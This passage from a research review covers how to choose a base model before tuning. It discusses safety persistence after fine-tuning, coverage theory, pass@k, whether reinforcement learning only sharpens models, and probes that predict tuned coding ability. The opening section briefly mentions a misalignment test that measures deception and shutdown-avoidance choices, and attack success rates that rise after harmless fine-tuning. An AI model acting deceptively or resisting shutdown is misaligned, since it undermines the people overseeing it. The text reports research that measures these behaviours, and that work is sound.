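Some effects of pre-training also fade with tuning. Tice and colleagues gave their models personality questionnaires and found that post-training removed most of the differences between the models. On the misalignment test, telling the tuned version of Llama 2 7B to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered its misaligned choices from 44.1% to 18.8%, a larger change than most of those from altering the pre-training data.

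A developer may be able to make safety behavior more persistent after pre-training. Shang and colleagues had SmolLM2 write answers to safety prompts and trained it to match SafeLM's token probabilities at each step. Later fine-tuning raised the new model's attack success rate by an average of 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 for SmolLM2 with ordinary safety tuning. The new model also kept much more general ability than SafeLM. If this method works widely, a lack of safety data in pre-training is a weaker reason to reject a capable base model.

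The base model may still matter. The Olmo 3 comparison holds it fixed, so it does not measure how much another base model would have changed the results. Differences are also hard to detect when attack rates are near zero. The tuning data do seem to determine most of a model's refusal behaviour just after SFT, but pre-training has a clearer effect on what happens afterwards and on behaviour that the tuning did not target. In the misalignment test, for example, the tuning data included about 150,000 safety examples, but these mostly concerned misuse and toxicity, not deception or avoiding shutdown. Examples that covered those behaviours might have reduced the effect of pre-training.

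### What a decisive comparison would need

To separate the two influences, researchers would have to tune several base models with several recipes and analyse each score as

score = overall average + base-model effect + recipe effect + interaction + noise

The interaction measures how much the effect of a recipe depends on the base model. In the toxic-data experiment, the ToxiGen score after DPO was 0.4 points lower than after SFT for the clean model, but 10.2 points lower for the model with 10% toxic text. The two models' scores differed by 1.7 points after SFT and 11.4 after DPO. When interactions are this large, the result can't be attributed entirely to either the base model or the tuning data.

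The candidates should resemble the base models developers choose between. Most of these experiments deliberately varied the safety data, and none compared the effects of pre-training in a model above eight billion parameters. Published base models of similar size and ability may differ much less. Researchers would also need to repeat both pre-training and tuning to measure chance variation. Tice and colleagues estimate that one of their models cost about $35,000, so three runs of each of their four main versions would cost about $420,000.

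The choice of test can also change the conclusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 8B on GSM8K and found that the tuned model was less harmful than the starting model on one safety benchmark but more harmful on another. A comparison should therefore use several tests, including tests of over-refusal.

Researchers would also need about 2,300 independent requests per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an attack success rate of 1% from one of 2%. HarmBench has 320 in the Olmo 3 suite. They could then use the same models to test adversarial prompts, hazardous knowledge and persistence under several kinds of harmless fine-tuning, with more than one learning rate for each kind.

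## Which base models gain from reinforcement learning: theory and experiments

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model itself produces, so how much a base model gains from it depends partly on correct answers the model produces too rarely to affect an ordinary test score much.

Suppose Model A solves 30% of tasks every time and never solves the rest, while Model B has a 25% chance of solving any task on each attempt. This is the share of tasks that each model solves at least once:

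| Attempts per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | 30% | 44% |
| 4 | 30% | 68% |
| 16 | 30% | 99% |

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Model A's answers to a problem would be either all correct or all wrong, so none would score above the average and A would learn nothing. Almost every group of 16 answers from Model B would contain both correct and wrong ones, so B could learn from them, but a developer who compared the two models on single attempts would choose A.

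### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a quantity that captures this difference:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = Pr[ π(*y*|*x*) / π̂(*y*|*x*) ≥ *N* ]

Here *x* is a prompt from some distribution μ, *y* is a complete response, and *N* is the number of attempts. The symbol π stands for a reference that produces good responses, such as the source of the training data, and π̂ is the base model. The formula gives the share of the reference's responses that are at least *N* times less likely under the base model than under the reference. Despite the name, a lower value means better coverage.

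If each task has one correct answer and the reference always gives it, Model B's ratio is 4 on every task, so its coverage profile is 0 for any *N* above 4. Model A's ratio is 1 on 30% of tasks and infinite on the others, so its coverage profile stays at 0.7 however many attempts the model gets.

Best-of-*N* sampling draws *N* responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. To see why it needs good coverage, suppose that 40% of the time the reference gives a response that is at least 2*N* times less likely under the model. The model gives one of these responses at most 40%/(2*N*) of the time, so the chance of getting one in *N* attempts is at most 20%. If only these responses earn a reward, best-of-*N* succeeds at least 20 percentage points less often than the reference.

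Good coverage is also enough for best-of-*N* to work. If Cov_M is at most one half and *N* is at least 2*M* ln(1/ε), best-of-*N* falls short of the reference by at most Cov_M + ε. For example, if *M* = 10, ε = 0.01 and Cov_10 = 0.05, 93 attempts are enough to come within 6 points of the reference.

### Why average loss can mislead

Pre-training lowers a model's average loss, and with it the average of ln(π/π̂), known as the KL divergence. Coverage depends instead on how often that logarithm is very large. Suppose Model C gives the correct answer a probability of 1/4 on every task, so its average loss is ln 4, or 1.39. Model D gives the correct answer a probability of 1 on nine tasks out of ten and 1 in 22,000 on the tenth, so its average loss is 1.0. Model D has the lower loss, but with 16 attempts per task it solves 90% of tasks, while Model C solves 99%.

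A low KL divergence does guarantee some coverage, because

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln *N* − 1)

With 100 attempts, a divergence of 1 means coverage fails on at most 28% of responses. At a divergence of 10, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The divergence for a whole response tends to grow with its length, so the guarantee is weakest for long answers. Coverage doesn't necessarily get worse with length, however. When Chen and colleagues trained small models to find paths through graphs, the divergence grew in proportion to path length, but coverage stayed about the same.

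In another of their graph experiments, coverage got worse while loss kept improving. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training data showed one of them. One rule determined which path was shown in 90% of the graphs, and the opposite rule applied in the other 10%. The model could not easily tell the two kinds of graph apart. Its divergence fell throughout training, but its coverage was best partway through. After that, the model kept improving on the common kind of graph but got worse on the rare kind.

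### Choosing a checkpoint by tournament

Nobody can compute the coverage profile of an ordinary base model, because the formula requires the reference's probability for each response. Distillation is an exception, since the reference is a teacher model with known probabilities. For other cases, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that requires only a set of example responses and the candidates' probabilities for them. It compares each candidate with every other and measures the share of responses to which the other model assigns at least *N* times as much probability. It then selects the candidate whose highest share in any comparison is lowest.

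In this invented tournament with *N* = 10, each row shows how often a rival gives a response at least ten times as much probability as the candidate does:

| Candidate | Against early | Against middle | Against late | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | – | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| Middle checkpoint | 1% | – | 3% | 3% |
| Late checkpoint | 5% | 4% | – | 5% |

The middle checkpoint wins the tournament. In the graph experiment, tournaments of this kind picked checkpoints that solved more problems over many attempts than the checkpoint with the lowest divergence did.

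The theoretical guarantee is looser. With *N* = 100, one version bounds the winner's coverage at 1,000 attempts in terms of the best candidate's coverage at 10 plus an error term of about 0.1, all up to a constant factor. A more complicated tournament removes the error term by also sampling responses from the candidates, but it assumes that one candidate is already close to the reference.

The theory also assumes that the training data contain good responses to the task, and that prompts follow the same distribution in pre-training and post-training. The main result about next-token prediction, that it improves coverage faster than it improves average loss, also assumes that some model of the kind being trained could match the data exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning are unknown, since their proofs concern best-of-*N*. They ran no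 reinforcement learning, so the tournament is a promising idea for choosing a base model, but there is no direct evidence yet that it works for this.

### Pass@k as a practical substitute

Developers can measure pass@k at large *k* instead. Researchers usually draw *n* answers to a problem, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. If 4 of 256 answers are correct, pass@1 for that problem is 1.6% and pass@64 is 69%.

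Guessing also scores well at large *k*. A model that picks at random among four options is right 25% of the time, so it reaches 99% at *k* = 16, just as Model B does. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore recommends checking a sample of the successful answers for valid reasoning.

Qu also tested how much reinforcement learning depends on occasional successes. The test used operations on five-digit strings. One operation rotated the string by one place, and another added three to its first digit. Three small models learned each operation separately, and some versions also trained on 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. Qu then trained every version with the same GRPO procedure on problems with two to four operations.

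| Model | Combined examples | Pass@1 before (%) | Pass@64 before (%) | Pass@1 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 100 | 6.4 | 18.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 300 | 75.1 | 89.3 | 98.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | 100 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 31.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | 300 | 19.2 | 53.3 | 86.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47.6 |
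| Gemma 3 1B | 100 | 54.8 | 63.3 | 97.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 300 | 96.0 | 98.7 | 98.9 |

All three models could perform each operation on its own almost perfectly, but without examples that combined operations, they solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning did not improve the two Qwen models. Gemma improved because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before this training began. Even such rare successes can be enough, and a small test set can easily miss them. A developer should therefore measure pass@k on the problems the model will train on.

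Pass@k also tracks the results of reinforcement learning across checkpoints of a single model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning directly to its checkpoints. At the checkpoint taken after 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to 18%, although some runs from early checkpoints failed. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it. But the later checkpoints were also more capable overall, so ranking them by the number of pre-training tokens might have worked just as well.

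Their results also show that the model with the highest final score does not necessarily gain the most. On MATH, a four-billion-parameter model finished ahead of the one-billion-parameter model but gained no more from reinforcement learning. The smaller model's gain was much larger when its pre-training included an additional 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning. Someone choosing a base model for a product should compare expected final scores, because a large gain may only reflect a low starting point.

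Pass@k at large *k* seems most useful for separating candidates whose single-attempt scores (pass@1) are close. In robot-control experiments, *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found that pass@k at large *k* predicted reinforcement learning results among checkpoints with similar pass@1. It did not rank all the checkpoints correctly. When much earlier checkpoints with lower pass@1 were included, the best starting point could depend on the task and the amount of further training.

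### When a high score after SFT misleads

Many developers run SFT before reinforcement learning and continue with whichever version scores highest after SFT. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice using more than a million GPU-hours. They trained hundreds of models on mathematics, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct and Qwen 3 4B Base. For SFT, they varied how many examples they used, how they selected them and how many passes they made through them. They then ran GRPO at least four times for each SFT recipe and reported the best result, averaged over seven mathematics tests.

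More SFT often raised a model's score without making it a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Mistral's score after SFT rose for up to four passes through the same data, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped rising after two. In one comparison on Llama, training on varied examples without repetition led to a MATH-500 score about 5% lower after SFT but about 6% higher after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions also raised SFT scores quickly but led to worse final results. These solutions were closer to what the model already wrote, so it could learn them easily without learning much about harder problems.

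The researchers propose two better predictors. One is the loss on solved examples kept out of SFT, which rises when a model overfits to repeated examples even if its test score is still improving. The other is pass@64, which they estimated from 256 answers to each problem. These are the Spearman correlations with scores after reinforcement learning:

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Held-out loss |
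|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Selection of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.94 | not applicable |
| Selection of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | 0.98 | not applicable |

Kang and colleagues did not use held-out loss to compare different selections of examples, because the loss depends partly on how closely the training examples resemble the held-out ones. In the experiments that varied the amount of training, they fitted a line to half the versions and used it to predict the final scores of the rest. For Llama, pass@64 explained 87% of the variation and pass@1 explained 57%. For Mistral, held-out loss explained 79%, pass@64 explained 57%, and pass@1 explained 29%. Each of these analyses covers only 10 to 17 versions of a model, so the exact figures are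 uncertain.

The correlations also compare versions of a single model after SFT, not different base models, and both models in the table were already instruction-tuned at the start. Qwen 3, the only base model, is missing because its versions' final scores were too close together. SFT raised its scores substantially, but its scores after reinforcement learning were often no higher than without SFT. The model's best result came from training on a mixture of the longest and shortest solutions.

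### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen a model?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways to solve problems or only makes it use existing ones more often, an effect called sharpening. If reinforcement learning only sharpens, it can only reinforce solutions that the base model already finds, even if rarely.

Yue, Chen and colleagues made the best-known case for sharpening in 2025. According to Qu, they found that models scored higher on single attempts after reinforcement learning, but that the base models often caught up given enough attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that such a limit might exist because the model earns no reward on the problems that most need a new method. It argues that a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this.

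*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) provides similar evidence outside mathematics, from tests of factual recall. Reinforcement learning gave models a clear advantage with up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed as attempts approached 256. The training had apparently made the models better at retrieving facts they already stored.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found evidence for both sides. They trained Qwen 3 14B Base and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. In most cases, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially on mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the Qwen model rarely solved, the model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

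Even pass@1024 can rise without the model learning a new method. If a model's existing method solves a problem in one attempt in 2,000, the model has a 40% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. If training makes that success ten times as likely on each attempt, the chance rises to 99%. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of reasoning, that changing how often a model picks each strategy can widen or narrow its coverage without adding any strategies.

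They also compared the methods that the Qwen model used on 240 questions, sampling 16 answers to each question before training and 16 after. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as sharpening would predict. However, 12.7% of the later answers used a method that was absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Some of these methods may not have been new to the model, since a method it used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

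The best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities comes from experiments that control what a model has learned beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught models individual functions but no combinations of them. Qu reports that reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine functions, and that they could apply this skill in new settings. In Qu's own experiment, which follows the same design, reinforcement learning raised pass@64 from 18% to 48% for the Qwen 3 model that had seen 100 combined examples. A model can therefore learn to combine skills much more widely, but in Qu's tests it always needed some successes to start from.

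Results can also depend on how researchers test the base model. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which gains persisted at large *k*. One used longer training across several subjects, and the other had a judge check the reasoning. In the paper's own experiments, reinforcement learning seemed to widen coverage greatly when the prompt template suppressed the base model's written reasoning. When the template let the base model reason, coverage did not increase overall, though pass@1 still rose by 7.2 points.

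The gains from reinforcement learning may also depend on earlier stages of training. On GSM8K, Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when they applied it directly to base checkpoints, but raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32 when they ran SFT first. They conclude that SFT may be what limits a model's exploration. But 32 attempts are far fewer than the hundreds at which other researchers saw base models catch up, so this result does not refute theirs.

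Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 4B Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this gain without training the base model. They first used power sampling, which makes likely responses even more likely, and found no consistent gain on AIME. They then had the base model write each answer, but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" was enough to recover 35%.

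These results rule out a crude form of sharpening, in which training just favours the base model's most likely responses. Reinforcement learning favours correct responses, which may be unlikely before training, so the results do not rule out the version of sharpening that Yue and colleagues defend. Power sampling also left 22% of AIME responses without a final answer, compared with 12% for ordinary sampling, which may have lowered its scores.

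For someone choosing a base model, the dispute matters mainly on problems that none of the candidates ever solve. Both sides expect reinforcement learning to help a candidate on problems it solves occasionally.

### Why Qwen and Llama responded differently

In 2025 several teams reported that the same reinforcement learning improved Qwen models much more than Llama models. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 3B with Llama 3.2 3B on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. They linked Qwen's larger gain to four behaviors it already showed: checking its work, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Llama caught up after a little training on examples of these behaviors, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. Qu notes that continued pre-training on text rich in such behaviors also helped, so developers may be able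 to fix this weakness before reinforcement learning.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) made Qwen's gains harder to interpret. Rewarding Qwen 2.5 Math 7B at random raised its MATH-500 score by about 21 points, compared with 29 points for rewarding correct answers. Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards. During training, the Qwen model more often wrote code as part of its reasoning. It already had this habit before training, and the habit tended to go with correct answers. Training may have strengthened it even though the random rewards carried no information about which answers were right.

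Contamination is another possible explanation. Kang and colleagues warn that it casts doubt on results from models used in many studies, citing *Reasoning or Memorization?* by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025). Given the first part of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen 2.5 Math 7B could often complete it exactly, while Llama 3.1 8B rarely could. On newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards no longer produced a steady gain. If a model has memorised a test, a small change in its behaviour may be enough to make it produce the answers. Contamination is less likely to explain the Countdown results, so reasoning habits probably account for some of the difference between the two families.

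The contrast does not appear in every experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained three base models with the same recipe and got almost equal gains on MATH-500:

| Base model | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 71.1 | 84.4 | 13.3 | 46% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 76.0 | 89.3 | 13.3 | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2 | 59.3 | 13.1 | 24% |

Llama gained as many points as the Qwen models, but its error rate fell by a much smaller proportion, and it finished 25 points behind the smaller Qwen model. Llama also has fewer parameters than either Qwen model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model family.

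A developer choosing between Qwen and Llama could test both on problems written after their pre-training data cutoffs, and briefly train each with random rewards as a control. If a model gains almost as much from random rewards as from correct ones, its improvement is weak evidence that it would learn to solve unfamiliar problems.

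## Correlation studies: predicting tuned performance from the untuned model

Many developers release both a base model and the version they tuned from it, so researchers can test a probe without training anything. They run the probe on each base model, collect the tuned version's test scores, and calculate the correlation between the two. These studies cost little and can include models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Their main weakness is that every developer uses a different tuning recipe.

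### Why base models are hard to test directly

Besides making up new questions, a base model may repeat the one it was asked, add background without answering, or answer in a way that people find unhelpful, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues observed in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). Multiple-choice tests don't require a written answer, but a weak model may fail to reply with an option's letter. Luan and colleagues left out the list of options and compared the perplexity of each answer as a continuation of the question. They applied both methods to MMLU-Pro throughout the pre-training of a one-billion-parameter model. Kendall's tau between the score and the number of training steps was 0.38 with letters and 0.78 with full answers, so the full-answer scores rose much more consistently as training progressed.

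Agent tasks are harder still. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real code repositories, and a model has to edit the code until the repository's tests pass. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran six base models on it in *Before They Can Solve*, a study led by NVIDIA. Five solved none of the problems, while Qwen 3.5 35B solved 20.2%, although its tuned version ranks only fourth of the six. The researchers suspect that the base model was more familiar with the format that agents use.

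Some formats favour the base model instead. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), base models recalled facts at least as well as their tuned versions in all eight comparisons. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.88 as a base model completing sentences, while its tuned version scored 0.59.

### Prompting with a few example answers

An early way around these problems was to show the base model how an assistant writes. Lin and colleagues first measured how much tuning had changed Llama 2 7B. They had the chat version answer 1,000 questions and checked how the base model ranked each token of the answers. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Many of the remaining tokens were stylistic or cautionary, such as "However" and "Thank".

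This suggested that a prompt might achieve much of what tuning does. The researchers' method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and three fixed examples before each question. The example answers are polite and well structured, and end with a summary. With this prompt, the Mistral 7B base model scored 4.63 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own tuned version.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) later got less favourable results when it applied the same prompt to more base models and scored them on MT-Bench, which has two turns per conversation. On the first turn, the prompted models came fairly close to their tuned versions, but only Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B matched them, and both had been in the original study. On the second turn, the prompted models did much worse, perhaps because the prompt's three examples contain no follow-up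 questions.

Both studies compared each base model with its own tuned version. Comparing the ranking of several prompted base models with the ranking of their tuned versions would be more useful for choosing a base model. A base model may also match its tuned version just because the developer tuned it lightly, and Mistral's tuned version had been through SFT only.

### RuDE: picking the better of two answers

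Recognising a good answer may be easier for a base model than writing one. Li and colleagues based RuDE on this idea. They took requests and grading criteria from HealthBench, AdvancedIF, WritingBench and PRBench (a rubric benchmark for law and finance).

For each request, Gemini 3 Pro writes an answer, GPT-4.1 checks it against every criterion, and Gemini revises it until it meets them all. Gemini then writes a second answer of about the same length that breaks one, three or five of the criteria and meets the rest. For WritingBench, which has fewer criteria per request, the second answer breaks one to three. GPT-4.1 checks this answer too. Software then labels the two answers A and B in random order, and the base model must pick the better one.

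In one example, a hospital pharmacist asks for the dose of an antibiotic for an 85-year-old with weak kidneys. Both answers recommend the same safer treatment and backup dose, but only the correct one includes a question about whether the infection is resistant to the drugs.

The full set has 28,683 pairs. The researchers checked 100 by hand and agreed with 92% of the labels. They also tried two simpler ways of making pairs. When they paired the best and worst of 32 ordinary answers, the two base models they tested picked the right one only 7% to 29% of the time. When they had a model rewrite a single passage to break a criterion, Qwen 3 30B scored 79.2% and Qwen 3 235B scored 80.6%, so the test hardly distinguished them.

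They then ran RuDE on 16 base models. This selection shows accuracy with the largest number of broken criteria:

| Base model | Parameters (billions) | AdvancedIF | HealthBench | WritingBench | PRBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 | 43.4 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 39.5 | 41.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 41.3 | 37.9 | 45.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4 | 64.4 | 53.9 | 50.1 | 45.7 | 53.5 |
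| Qwen 2.5 14B | 14 | 69.9 | 63.6 | 59.9 | 50.0 | 60.9 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 106 | 73.4 | 66.4 | 57.9 | 50.1 | 62.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 | 80.5 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 51.8 | 64.2 |
| Seed OSS 36B | 36 | 86.6 | 76.8 | 63.0 | 58.4 | 71.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 83.5 | 77.7 | 80.1 | 57.6 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 | 93.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 64.6 | 78.8 |

Fewer broken criteria make the task harder. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy on AdvancedIF falls from 93.1% with five to 70.1% with one.

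Li and colleagues report Pearson correlations above 0.9 between these scores and the tuned versions' scores on the original benchmarks. Perplexity predicted AdvancedIF scores slightly better than RuDE did (0.93 against 0.91), but had almost no correlation with HealthBench scores (0.04). RuDE's advantage was therefore that it worked across subjects. Running RuDE on all 16 models took about 100 GPU-hours.

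The team also trained three base models with reinforcement learning on HealthBench, using its criteria as rewards. After 200 steps, Qwen 2.5 14B scored highest, followed by Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the order RuDE had predicted. This is better evidence than the correlations in two respects, because all three models received the same training and the 4B model beat the 7B model despite having far fewer parameters. But a random ranking of three models would be correct one time in six, and both the probe and the rewards used criteria from HealthBench.

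### A choice of letter, not a comparison of likelihoods

The formula that Li and colleagues give for RuDE compares the probability of each whole answer. A pair counts as correct if

log *p*(*y⁺*|*x*) > log *p*(*y⁻*|*x*)

where *y⁺* is the answer that meets every criterion and *y⁻* is the degraded one. They justify this with DPO, which raises the first probability relative to the second. A base model that already prefers the better answer has less to change.

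The reported scores almost certainly come from a choice between A and B, rather than a comparison of separately computed likelihoods. The prompt shows both answers together, after two solved examples, one with the answer A and the other with B. The clearest evidence is that the scores changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Separately computed likelihoods would give identical results in either order. The average change was small (0.6 points), but Qwen 3 14B fell from 68.5% to 59.9%, which would move it from seventh place to thirteenth of 16.

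The argument from DPO therefore doesn't directly apply to the published numbers. A letter choice depends on understanding the task and comparing two long texts, and a model could do both well without giving the better answer a higher probability.

Some scores are also oddly far below the 50% expected from guessing. Chance can't explain this. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 39.5% on more than 4,500 PRBench pairs, with a 95% interval of less than two points either way. A habit of always answering A can't explain it either, because the order is random. Li and colleagues give no explanation, but two are likely. The model may tend to prefer the degraded answer, perhaps because the instructions for writing it call for a confident tone that hides the flaw. Or the model may often fail to give a usable letter, which the software would count as wrong. A model that gave no usable letter for a fifth of the pairs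 and guessed on the rest would score 40%.

If missing letters are the cause, RuDE partly measures whether a base model can follow the test's format, which is the problem it was meant to avoid. Reporting the share of unusable outputs would show whether this is the case.

### APTBench and its faulty questions

The same approach can turn agent tasks into questions that a base model can answer. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) built *APTBench* this way because ordinary benchmarks were poor predictors of agent performance. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU before tuning differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified afterwards.

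The study's 5,982 questions about software and web research come from records of people and agents completing tasks. Some show the first steps of a task and ask for the best next step from a list, or for the exact next command. Others ask which lines of code contain a bug. Language models wrote many of the wrong options by degrading the right one.

Models of similar size got very different scores. On the software questions, Qwen 3 4B averaged 38.8 and SmolLM3 3B averaged 24.3, a gap the researchers attribute mainly to training data. Formatting may explain other gaps. GLM 4.5 scored zero at writing the next command when fixing a bug, while the smaller GLM 4.5 Air scored 27.0. If GLM 4.5 had matched Air on that task, its average would have been higher than Air's instead of lower.

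Yu and colleagues later audited 1,682 of the software questions. They used an automated review that included running code, and counted a question as invalid if the answer marked correct was wrong or another option was also right.

| Type of question | Questions | Invalid (%) | Rank correlation with tuned SWE-bench Verified scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the patch that fixes a bug | 232 | 27.2 | 0.83 |
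| Choose the next step | 243 | 33.3 | 0.81 |
| Choose a test for a bug | 1,060 | 42.5 | 0.32 |
| Solve an installation error | 147 | 90.5 | 0.77 |
| All four | 1,682 | 43.2 | not reported |

In one question, options A and C were the same sentence, but only A counted as correct. The auditors were promoting a rival probe, and an automated review can make mistakes, but errors like this are easy to confirm.

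The last column comes from ten base models that the NVIDIA team tested, and it shows that a high correlation can prove little. Nine in ten of the questions about installation errors were invalid, yet scores on those questions still ranked the models much as SWE-bench Verified did. The best predictor in APTBench measured word overlap with the correct answers to web-research questions in Chinese, and its rank correlation with coding performance was 0.99. With 21 measures, one may do that well partly by luck, but the result also suggests that generally better models tend to do better on almost any test, even a badly made one.

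### The decisive step in a coding task

Yu and colleagues designed their own probes so that running the code would decide what counts as correct. They start with records of strong tuned models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, solving coding problems. They replay each record and run the problem's tests after steps that changed the code. The decisive step is the first one after which the tests pass:

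*T** = min { *T* : *V*(*P*≤*T*) = 1 }

Here *P*≤*T* is the combined change to the code after step *T*, and *V* is 1 if that change passes the tests and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent edits the code at steps 5, 8 and 11, and the tests fail after step 5 and pass after step 8. The decisive step is 8, so the researchers give the base model steps 1 to 7 and examine what it does next. The base model doesn't have to reach that point on its own, which most untuned models fail to do.

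The first probe is the bits per byte of the recorded action at the decisive step, given everything before it. The researchers leave out the fixed formatting of the tool call, which base models may not know. Small differences in this measure can mean large differences in probability, the kind that coverage theory concerns. On one set of problems, Nemotron 3 Nano scored 0.149 and Qwen 3.5 35B scored 0.092, which makes a correct action of 100 bytes about 50 times as likely under the Qwen model.

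Their second probe, Patch MCQ, offers the recorded action alongside three alternatives that failed the tests. Models tend to favour certain letters, so the researchers ask each question four times, moving every option through all four positions. The answer is the option *o* with the highest average

*p̄*(*o*) = ¼ Σᵣ *p*(letter of *o* in arrangement *r*)

In the main version, the model first writes up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

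The third probe lets the base model continue the work for up to three steps:

prefix pass@*K* = share of records for which at least one of *K* continuations passes the tests

It counts any working solution as correct, while the other two count only the recorded one. But it requires the most help with format. The researchers add a line asking for an edit and write the opening characters of the tool call themselves. In a small trial, writing those characters raised the share of usable actions from 27% to 50%.

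Patch MCQ also directly compares the two scoring methods that RuDE's description confuses. The rank correlation with tuned performance was 0.67 when the team scored each option separately by its likelihood, 0.81 when the model chose a letter, and 0.87 when it reasoned first. Luan and colleagues had found that letters worked worse than full answers, but their models were tiny and their answers short. A single wrong character can make a long patch fail but has little effect on the patch's total likelihood.

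### Results for ten pairs of models

The team compared ten base models with the tuned versions their developers had released, using rank correlations with three tests of the tuned versions. The decisive steps come from DeepSWE, a separate set of coding problems in several programming languages.

| Measurement on the base model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
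| Bits per byte at the decisive step | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Prefix pass@32 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Patch MCQ | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| RepoBench, next line of code in a repository | 0.83 | not reported | 0.51 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a program's output | 0.76 | not reported | 0.52 |
| MBPP, short functions | 0.09 | not reported | 0.04 |
| HumanEval, short functions | −0.39 | not reported | −0.57 |

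Measuring bits per byte at every step instead of only at the decisive one lowered the first figure from 0.96 to 0.92. The poor results for short functions may be partly due to a narrow range of scores. The base models scored between 67% and 86% on MBPP, while their tuned versions scored between 39% and 81% on SWE-bench Verified.

To remove the effect of different tuning recipes, the team also gave three of the base models the same SFT on 16.8 billion tokens.

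| Base model | SWE-bench Verified after the same SFT (%) | Developer's own version (%) | Bits per byte | Patch MCQ (%) | Prefix pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 28.5 | 38.8 | 0.149 | 33.4 | 13.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 53.1 | 60.5 | 0.100 | 34.4 | 34.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 61.2 | 69.2 | 0.092 | 36.2 | 46.9 |

When the decisive steps came from a benchmark called SWE-Pro, all three probes ranked the models in this check correctly. When the steps came from DeepSWE, bits per byte and Patch MCQ each got one of the three pairs wrong. However, SWE-Pro gave Patch MCQ its lowest correlation across the ten models, 0.61. Yu and colleagues therefore treat the check as a sign that the trend continues, not as a precise estimate.

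### How much ten models can show

A correlation from ten models is imprecise. The usual approximation converts a correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ ln( (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*) )

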